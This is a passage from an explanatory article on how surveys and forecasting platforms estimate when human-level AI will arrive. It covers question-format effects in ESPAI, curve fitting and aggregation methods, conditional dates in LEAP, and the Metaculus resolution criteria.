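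Zhang and colleagues add that none of the significant results in this analysis would survive Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, and they ask anyone who cites the results to mention this. When a regression tests many predictors, one may look significant by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each. Counting only this regression's 16 predictors, the strongest would need a *p*-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The coefficient for the format is 2.9 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.004, just above that threshold.

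That is not a good reason to dismiss the effect. The correction guards against picking out, after the fact, a predictor that looks significant by chance, but the 2016 survey had already given a reason to expect this effect. The 2023 sample is also about six times as large. If individual answers varied as much as in 2019, the standard error would be about 0.08, and a halving of the wait would be more than eight standard errors from no effect.

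### Why would the format change the answer?

Nobody has established why forecasts are later when the question fixes the years. One possibility is that the list of years acts as an anchor. A researcher who would have said "20 years" unprompted sees 10, 20 and 40 and may decide that 40 years is reasonable for something this difficult.

Forecasts of narrower milestones provide some indirect evidence. The 2016 survey offered 10, 20 and 50 years for these. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues offered 1, 5 and 10 years, and its forecasts were earlier than the 2016 ones for 13 of 18 milestones. ESPAI kept the 10, 20 and 50 years, and its later rounds gave later dates than 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks. The recontacted researchers who had the fixed-probabilities version, which showed no list of years, gave longer waits for milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (*p* = 0.041).

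That is roughly what anchoring predicts, but the comparison is loose because only 41 recontacted people gave milestone forecasts, and the 2019 survey asked when milestones would be achieved, not when they would be feasible. A proper test would randomly ask some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. If the two groups gave different probabilities for 20 years, the difference would be due to the list of years. ESPAI has varied its own list only by accident. Its HLMI question stops at 40 years, while the others go to 50, because of a mistake in the 2016 survey that Grace and colleagues kept for consistency.

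Another possible explanation is that people avoid extreme probabilities. They may write 10% when they think 3%, or 85% when they think 97%. This can happen only when the question fixes the years, because the fixed-probabilities version supplies the percentages. It would make the fixed-years curve flatter, with higher probabilities early on and lower ones later.

Avoiding extremes may affect some respondents, but it can't be the main cause of the difference in the HLMI answers. The fixed-years group gave lower probabilities at all three dates, including 10% within 10 years, where the other group's answers imply about 23%. A pull towards the middle would have raised that 10%. It also wouldn't move the 50% year of someone like Dana, because 50% is already in the middle.

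The fixed-probabilities question also assumes that there is a year for each probability. Someone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist has no year to give for 50%, but can easily answer the fixed-years question with, say, 5%, 10% and 20%. ESPAI respondents could type "never", and some did, but a question that begins "How many years until" doesn't suggest that answer.

Taken literally, this problem affects only people who seriously doubt that HLMI will ever come. It can't easily explain why the wait for a 10% chance also doubled, since few researchers would put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 10%. But the wording may also affect people without such doubts. Asking how long HLMI will take may encourage them to imagine it arriving and count the years, while asking how likely it is may encourage them to think of reasons it might not arrive. Thinking of those reasons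 would lower the probabilities at every date, as in the 2023 answers, but no survey has tested this explanation.

### Subjective experience in AI

A more recent survey used both formats to ask about a different event, the arrival of an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that can perceive or feel from its own point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults surveyed in May 2024. Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by the time of the survey, by 2034 and by 2100. Others named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

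After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts (*p* = 0.882). The HLMI result didn't recur, at least for the middle of the curve. In a rough comparison, the median answers do differ at the ends. The figures for 2034 under fixed probabilities again come from joining the median answers with straight lines.

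| Chance of AI with subjective experience | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, by 2034 | about 18% | 25% |
| Researchers, by 2100 | 90% | 70% |
| Public, by 2034 | about 18% | 30% |
| Public, by 2100 | at least 90% | 60% |

Here the fixed-years answers are higher at the early date and lower at the late one. We would expect this if people avoid extreme probabilities, but the fixed-years answers for HLMI were lower throughout. The format may affect answers differently for different events, or the different lists of years may have mattered.

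The finding of no difference is also weaker than it appears from the *p*-value. When the question fixed the probability, the median year for reaching a 50% chance was 2050 for both researchers and the public. When it fixed the year, nobody gave a probability for any date between 2034 and 2100, so for many people the 50% year depends on the shape of the fitted curve over those 66 years.

In this survey, respondents who had to name years could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the public's median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently give more than a 75% chance that AI will have subjective experience by any date, so they have no year to name when asked when the probability will reach 90%.

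At least half the public were in that position, but the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. Unless the people asked to name years were very unusual, many of them gave a date that contradicted their own views.

### Which format should we believe?

The evidence doesn't favour either format. Grace and colleagues note that psychologists who study forecasting tend to fix the years, while earlier HLMI surveys fixed the probabilities. They cite 2016 work by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, and work by Joe Tidwell, Wallsten and Don Moore, that had already documented differences between the formats. But they found "no clear guidance" in this literature on which format gives more accurate forecasts. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues still listed what causes the effect and which format is more accurate as questions for future research.

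Forecasts of HLMI can't show which format is more accurate until HLMI arrives. Researchers could instead score each format on narrower milestones that AI has since reached or missed. But a few years of unexpectedly fast progress would favour whichever format gives earlier dates, so the test would also need milestones from slow periods.

Grace and colleagues take the effect as a sign that the forecasts may not be accurate in either format. They argue that if an apparently unimportant change in the question can change the answer this much, even the average of many answers is a poor guide. The size of the effect suggests that many researchers have no settled probability curve in mind and work one out roughly when asked, though it doesn't show that they know nothing about when HLMI will come.

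Surveys that used different formats are also hard to compare. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all fixed the probabilities, which probably made their dates earlier than an even mix of formats would have. To compare fairly with earlier surveys, AI Impacts used only the 2016 respondents who had answered the fixed-probability version. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2057, still later than the earlier surveys' range of 2035 to 2050.

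GovAI's 2018 survey of the American public fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the format that produces later dates among researchers. That format therefore can't explain the public's early dates. If it affects the public in the same way, fixing the probabilities instead would have produced even earlier dates and a wider gap between the public and researchers.

ESPAI averages the two formats. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities format gave 17 years and the fixed-years format gave 34, and the published figure was 24 years, or 2047. Averaging would correct the error only if the two formats were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they are. The 2047 date is seven years too late if the fixed-probabilities answers better reflect what researchers believe, and ten years too early if the fixed-years answers do.

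The average also depends on how many people get each format. If two thirds of the respondents had received the fixed-years version, the published date would have been later, even though the researchers' beliefs were the same. An even split is a sensible convention, and keeping it in every round makes the combined date useful for tracking changes in opinion, because the mix of formats stays the same. But it doesn't make 2047 a more accurate forecast than 2040 or 2057.

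## How is one headline year computed from hundreds of answers?

Grace and colleagues computed the 2047 date for HLMI from the answers of 1,714 people, who each gave three points on a probability curve. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Other researchers have fitted and combined such answers differently, which changes the 50% year little but can change the years for a 10% or 90% chance a great deal. The 50% year changes much more when researchers change which answers they include. It went from 2047 to 2073 when Adamczewski pooled the forecasts for all tasks with those for all occupations.

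### From three points to a curve

Half of ESPAI's respondents answer in years and the other half in probabilities. Researchers can't average "20 years" with "30%", so to combine the two groups they first have to turn each person's answers into a complete curve of probability over time. Adamczewski points out that curves also help compare rounds, because "in 10 years" meant 2026 to respondents in 2016 and 2033 to respondents in 2023.

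Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which have the formula

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *t* is the number of years since the survey, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Doubling the scale *θ* doubles the time the curve takes to reach any given probability. The shape *k* controls how the yearly chance of arrival changes over time. If *k* is 1, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, and if *k* is above 1, that chance starts low and grows.

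For each person, the researchers look for the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of squared errors,

Σ (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²

as small as possible, where *pᵢ* is the probability that goes with year *tᵢ* in the person's answers. This is the method of least squares. For someone who named 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years work well. The curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

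However, a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points. Suppose someone answers 5, 20 and 500 years. The same curve fits the first two answers, but by year 500 it has reached almost 100%, not 90%. That error adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum. A curve that rose slowly enough to be clearly below 100% at 500 years would miss the other two points by more, so the third answer has almost no effect on the least-squares fit.

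Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and that the largest error was always in the 10% or 90% answer, not the 50% one.

He blames the squared errors for part of this. If a person answers 90%, a curve that gives 80% and a curve that gives 99.98% are both about ten points off, so least squares treats them as equally bad. But the first curve doubles the person's doubt, from 10% to 20%, while the second almost removes it. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which for each point is

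−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is the person's probability and *q* is the curve's. Compared with a perfect fit, the log loss penalises 99.98% about fourteen times as heavily as 80%.

### What happens to "never"

Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so none can represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. In 2022, they had used the longest wait any other respondent gave. They report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis.

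That is reassuring about the number but not about the curve. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30, but also thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever build it. This person has to answer "never" when asked when the chance will reach 90%. Least squares then discards the 100 million years used for "never", just as it discarded the 500, and the fitted curve passes 99% after about 120 years, even though the respondent gave HLMI only an 80% chance of ever being built.

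Zhang and colleagues, who also used gamma curves, acknowledge the problem and advise readers to keep it in mind when reading the later years of their forecast. One remedy is to multiply each curve by a ceiling, the person's probability that HLMI will ever exist. But ESPAI doesn't ask for that probability, and three answers are too few to estimate a ceiling reliably as well as the curve's shape and scale.

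The choice of curve has surprisingly little effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points, and the average barely changed. He also tried the log loss and other standard families of curves, with similar results. This may be because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he writes that he still doesn't fully understand it. The choice of curve would be a greater concern for someone using the fitted curves to study individual respondents.

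### Three ways to combine the curves

Once each person has a curve, researchers can combine the curves in several ways. Three have produced published dates:

- Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities at each year. GovAI used the same method to get its 2026 date for the American public.
- Zhang and colleagues take the median of everyone's shapes and the median of everyone's scales, and draw the one gamma curve that has those two values.
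- Adamczewski takes the median of everyone's probabilities at each year.

An invented group of three people shows how much the choice can matter. Each person's curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the person's wait for a 50% chance. This is a gamma curve with a shape of 1. The three people's values of *m* are 10, 30 and 200 years.

| Years until a | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
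|---|---|---|---|
| Person with *m* = 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Person with *m* = 30 | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Person with *m* = 200 | 30 | 200 | 664 |
| Mean of the curves | 3.4 | 31 | about 350 |
| Median of the curves | 4.6 | 30 | about 100 |

The mean and the median almost agree on the 50% year, but the mean takes three and a half times as long to reach 90%. After 31 years the three people's probabilities are 88%, 51% and 10%, which average 50%. After 100 years they are 99.9%, 90% and 29%, which average 73%. By then the first two probabilities can't rise much further, so the mean can't reach 90% until the third reaches 70%, which takes nearly 350 years.

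If the most pessimistic person's *m* were 2,000 years instead of 200, the mean curve would reach 50% after 36 years and 90% after about 3,500. The median curve wouldn't change, because that person would still be the latest of the three. A 90% date from averaged curves can therefore depend mostly on how pessimistic the most pessimistic respondents are, and the gamma fits are least reliable for those respondents.

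In this example the method used by Zhang and colleagues gives the same curve as the median because all three people have the same shape. The results can differ when the shapes do. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 and scales of 100, 10 and 30 years. Their 50% waits are about 69, 17 and 140 years, so the median wait is 69. But the median shape is 2 and the median scale is 30, and a gamma curve with those values reaches 50% after about 50 years. That curve matches none of the three people's curves, because it combines one person's shape with another's scale.

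### Which average is best?

The mean is the probability someone would hold if they completely trusted the forecast of one respondent, picked at random, without knowing which one. When respondents disagree, the mean curve spreads out, so their disagreement adds to the uncertainty in the combined forecast. The median describes the middle of the group, regardless of how far away everyone else is. This limits the influence of absurd answers, but also that of a well-informed minority.

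Before analysing their data, Zhang and colleagues said they would use the mean. They switched to the median of the parameters because Joe Tidwell and colleagues had found evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. They also considered it simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers and less prone to pull forecasts towards the middle. They still ran the planned analysis as a check. For their 2019 survey, the two methods gave very similar 50% years, but the median method gave a steeper curve. They suspect the curve is steeper partly because using a gamma curve means assuming that HLMI will certainly arrive.

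In the 2016 survey, the choice of method affects the early forecast more than the 50% year. Using the mean gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Zhang and colleagues applied their own method to the same survey and got 2032 and 2058. The 50% year moves by only three years, but the wait for a 10% chance goes from nine years to 16, which would matter more to anyone planning for an early arrival.

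Adamczewski found the same pattern in 2023 for tasks, for all occupations and for each of the four jobs in the survey. In each case the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. The forecasts for all occupations best show why. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities, and a few high ones pull the mean up. For 2500, most are nearly certain that machines will be able to do every job, and the doubters pull the mean down.

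Averaging years instead of probabilities would let a few enormous answers dominate the result. In 2023 the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. Four answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would produce a mean that large among the 875 people who got that version of the question.

Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

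But one person who answers 0% makes the geometric mean zero for the whole group, and many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried limiting how extreme an answer could be. He found that the ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to the geometric mean with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks these limits discard too much information, since the questionnaire itself asks people when they would give 10% and 90%.

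Nobody can yet check which method works best for HLMI. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether he takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Using the median is one of four changes Adamczewski made when he reanalysed the 2023 answers. He was highly confident about the flexible curves, though they hardly affected the numbers. He was moderately confident about pooling the forecasts for tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). He was most confident about shading the graph to show the range that contains the middle half of respondents' curves.

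The shading shows that individual answers vary widely around the single line. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski tried shading the middle 95%, but it covered almost the whole graph.

His pooled forecast differs from both of the forecasts that Grace and colleagues had published separately:

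| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row differs from the others in two large ways, the pooling and the median. Adamczewski notes that without pooling, his method gives 50% years very similar to the published ones, so the move from 2047 to 2073 must come almost entirely from adding the answers about occupations.

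The other two columns are harder to explain, but a rough calculation helps. If he had pooled the answers with equal weight and kept the mean, the result would be the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves. If we join the published points with straight lines, that average reaches 20% in about 2037 and 50% in about 2080. In 2110 it is only 65%, halfway between 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations, so it would reach 80% much later.

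Pooling alone therefore moves the 20% year for HLMI from 2031 to about 2037, and using the median accounts for most of the remaining move to 2048. Pooling pushes the 80% year well past 2110, but using the median brings it back to 2103. That is earlier than the 80% year for either question alone, a result that pooling with the mean could never produce.

A forum post introducing the analysis was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. That is true of the 20% and 50% years, if people had been told only about HLMI, but the 80% year is seven years earlier than the published one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues had already published the forecast for occupations, so the later 50% year isn't a new finding about what researchers believe.

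### Should the two questions be pooled?

Adamczewski regards the two questions as two wordings of the same question. He expects most readers to remember only one number from the survey, and to pick that number themselves if the authors don't.

Grace and colleagues already merge answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, although the two formats' dates for a 50% chance were 17 years apart in 2023. This gives him a good reply to anyone who says that researchers should never merge answers that depend so heavily on the wording, because a consistent opponent of merging would have to publish four forecasts.

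Merging the formats is easier to defend than merging the questions about tasks and occupations. Both formats use exactly the same words for HLMI, so they concern the same event. But if respondents think an occupation is more than its tasks, the task and occupation questions concern different events, and the pooled 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

The pooled date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give the two questions equal weight. If every answer had counted once, occupation answers would have made up 31% of the total, and the mean of the pooled curves would have reached 50% in about 2068 instead of 2080, by the same straight-line method. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but no fact about AI or researchers' opinions makes them correct.

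Adamczewski argues that a survey has to combine different things to be useful, though he concedes that some purists would say researchers' opinion is unstable or undefined, and that the spread of answers isn't real disagreement. He also thinks the separate results should remain available, so the dispute is only about the headline year.

His advice to report two points on the curve, rather than the 50% year alone, is useful with or without pooling. For HLMI alone, the published curve would be reported as "20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110". That takes no more space than "2047" with an explanation, and readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a prediction that HLMI will arrive in a particular year.

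### One survey, three dates

Researchers answered the first ESPAI survey in May and June 2016, and their forecast for HLMI has since appeared with three different 50% years.

| 50% year | Who gives it | Answers used | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2057 | Grace and colleagues, in a comparison with Walsh's survey | probably the fixed-probabilities format only | median answer |
| 2058 | Zhang and colleagues | both formats | median shape and median scale |
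| 2061 | Grace and colleagues, as their main result | both formats | mean of the curves |

Grace and colleagues don't explain the 2057 figure in their article, but it matches AI Impacts' median for the fixed-probabilities format. Walsh also reported medians for that format, so 2057 is the fairest figure to compare with his 2061 for AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues calculated 2058 so they could compare the 2016 survey with their own 2019 survey using a single method.

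Dates can differ even when the listed method is the same. For all occupations, Adamczewski's table gives 2110 from the 2023 survey, while the published date is 2116, although the table lists the same gamma curves, squared errors and mean. Adamczewski writes that the earlier analysts had to run a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. He replaced the notebooks with open-source code that anyone can rerun with different settings, and AI Impacts planned to use it for later surveys.

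Comparing dates computed by different methods can create a false trend. Someone who compared 2057 from the 2016 survey with 2060 from the 2022 survey would conclude that researchers had come to expect high-level machine intelligence slightly later. When both dates are computed from the mean of the curves, the forecast moves one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

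## What do forecasting panels and platforms say?

Forecasting panels and platforms give dates from the late 2020s to the 2050s, for very different events. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date for the "first general AI system" has recently been as early as 2030.

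ESPAI and the other academic surveys have no rules for deciding when HLMI has arrived. Researchers can collect opinions without them, but panels and platforms also want to score forecasts. To do that, they need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. LEAP leaves the decision about AGI to a future vote of its panel, while Metaculus lists tests that an AI system must pass. Panelists can consider everything they know about AI, but they may disagree or be wrong. Test results are easier to check, but a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

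### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts roughly monthly through LEAP. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project, the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, most of whom had been among the most accurate 2% in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

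The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two requirements:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
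- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by the question's deadline. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

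### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The 2050 date is conditional, because it describes only the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. To get the overall probability for a year, we multiply the conditional probability by the chance that the condition holds:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same calculation for the other years gives:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
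|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall 50% year at about 2058. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes the forecast sound about eight years earlier than it is. For superforecasters, the overall chance reaches 40% by 2047.

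The conditional date is more misleading when the event is less likely to happen at all. If the experts had given AGI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, their conditional date could still have been 2050, but their unconditional 50% year would have been 2100.

The same problem arises with other LEAP questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2035, so the overall chance by 2035 is only about 31%.

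These calculations treat the medians as if they were one person's answers, but the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. In this invented example, three experts have a median probability of 80% and a median conditional chance of 50%:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Expert B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
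| Expert C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 27%. With other answers, multiplying could give a figure that is too low. The two figures match if the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner, because the same person then has the median answer in every column. That pattern seems plausible for most of the panel, so 2058 is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several years.

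### Why is LEAP's date later than ESPAI's?

ESPAI's latest 50% year for HLMI is 2042. LEAP's comparable date for AGI is probably between 2050 and 2058, because ESPAI also sets a condition, that science continues undisrupted, but it is weaker than LEAP's. We would expect LEAP's date to be the earlier one, since its AGI leaves out physical work, which ESPAI's HLMI includes.

Some clauses in LEAP's definition make AGI easier to reach than HLMI, while others make it harder:

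| | LEAP: AGI | ESPAI: HLMI | Likely effect on LEAP's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | excluded | included | earlier |
| Share of tasks | 90% in each non-physical occupation | every task | earlier |
| Cost | up to five times the human cost | below the human cost | earlier |
| Human comparator | 90th-percentile professional | "human workers" | later, if ESPAI means ordinary workers |
| Stage | commercially available | feasible | later |
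| Number of systems | one | any number | later, or no effect |
| Who decides | a majority of the panel | nobody | probably later |

The wait for a product to go on sale might add a year or two. The vote could add more, because a majority of the panel has to be convinced that AI beats excellent professionals in every desk job, including jobs most panelists know little about. But a panel impressed by a new product could vote too early.

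These delays may not be enough to outweigh all the clauses that make AGI easier to reach. LEAP's definition also refers to occupations, and ESPAI's respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. The same effect could have made LEAP's date later, but this is untested.

The respondents also differ. ESPAI surveys people who have published AI papers, while many of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. But Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the kinds of expert in the first three waves, few of them statistically significant. Unless forecasts of AGI are an exception, the economists probably don't explain the later date.

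The gap is more puzzling because LEAP's panelists answered about sixteen months after ESPAI's respondents, so they had seen newer models, and some of their other expectations had risen. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's importance in 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology like electricity and level 9 is one like agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so newcomers to the panel can't explain the rise.

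### Eight-hour software tasks

LEAP also asked about a narrower milestone that is easier to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and measures how long a task a model can complete. The median forecast for when a model would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

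The median expert therefore expects this milestone about twenty years before AGI, even if AGI arrives this century. The two forecasts are consistent, since programming is only one occupation and a day's task is much shorter than most projects.

The same survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. We can compare the answers with the longer-term forecasts by assuming that task length keeps growing at the rate each group predicted for 2026:

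| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | When that rate would reach eight hours | Forecast year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | autumn 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | end of 2027 | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months. Eight hours is only about one and a quarter doublings from 3.4 hours. Either the experts expect progress to slow considerably after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

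The public's answers are stranger, because someone who expected AI to reach three-hour tasks by December 2026 would have to think that reaching eight-hour tasks would take another decade. More likely, many people had no firm idea how quickly task length was growing.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that panelists forecast for the rest of 2026 had therefore already happened, though many of them had probably answered before 8 May.

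### Were the scenario answers probabilities?

In its first wave, LEAP described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

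But the survey hadn't asked for those chances. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that it asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The answer is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

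The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, the expert expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share *b* to choose it anyway. The expected share is

*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *p* is 23%, *a* is 85% and *b* is 20%, which are close to titotal's figures, the expected share is 35%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so someone whose actual probability is 23% should score best by answering 35%. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

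The formula also shows that an answer of 23% is consistent with very different probabilities of rapid progress. With the same *a* and *b*, it implies that the expert gives rapid progress about a 5% chance. If the expert instead thinks that 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would choose it by mistake, it implies about a 38% chance. The share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the expert is sure that the whole panel will vote correctly.

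Respondents may not have done this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted a share, so no formula can recover what the panel believed.

The institute accepted the correction. Its revised report states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also discussed the design with titotal. The team defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, the team said, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that the question lets a stubborn person report what their peers will think, separately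 from their own view. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence.

These are good reasons to ask about the panel's vote, but not to leave out a direct question. As titotal argued, someone who expects rapid progress and someone who expects the panel to vote at random could give the same answer. The institute could ask for both the probability of each scenario and the predicted votes, and score only the votes.

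Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very advanced. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower option, and calling this world "slow" might have made the faster ones seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything below the slow scenario too, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. This clarifies how to answer the question, but not whether the labels influenced people. Testing that would require giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

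LEAP's AGI question avoids confusing votes with probabilities, because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree. It still depends on the panel's judgement, but this matters less for a date as distant as 2100, because the panel would have had decades to notice its mistakes. A bigger problem is that LEAP is due to run only until 2028, so panelists were mostly forecasting a vote that may never take place.

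The Forecasting Research Institute published two more waves after the AGI question, but neither gave a new date for AGI. Both asked for forecasts under the slow and rapid scenarios. In the wave on risks, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the wave on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July and was reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast an American life expectancy of 85 in 2100 after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Combining such figures into one forecast requires the probability of each scenario, which the predicted votes can't provide.

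### Two definitions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, both opened in 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier standard. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a test of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense is needed to work out what a pronoun refers to.
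- Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires one system to meet four criteria:

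- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine.
- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in every field.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

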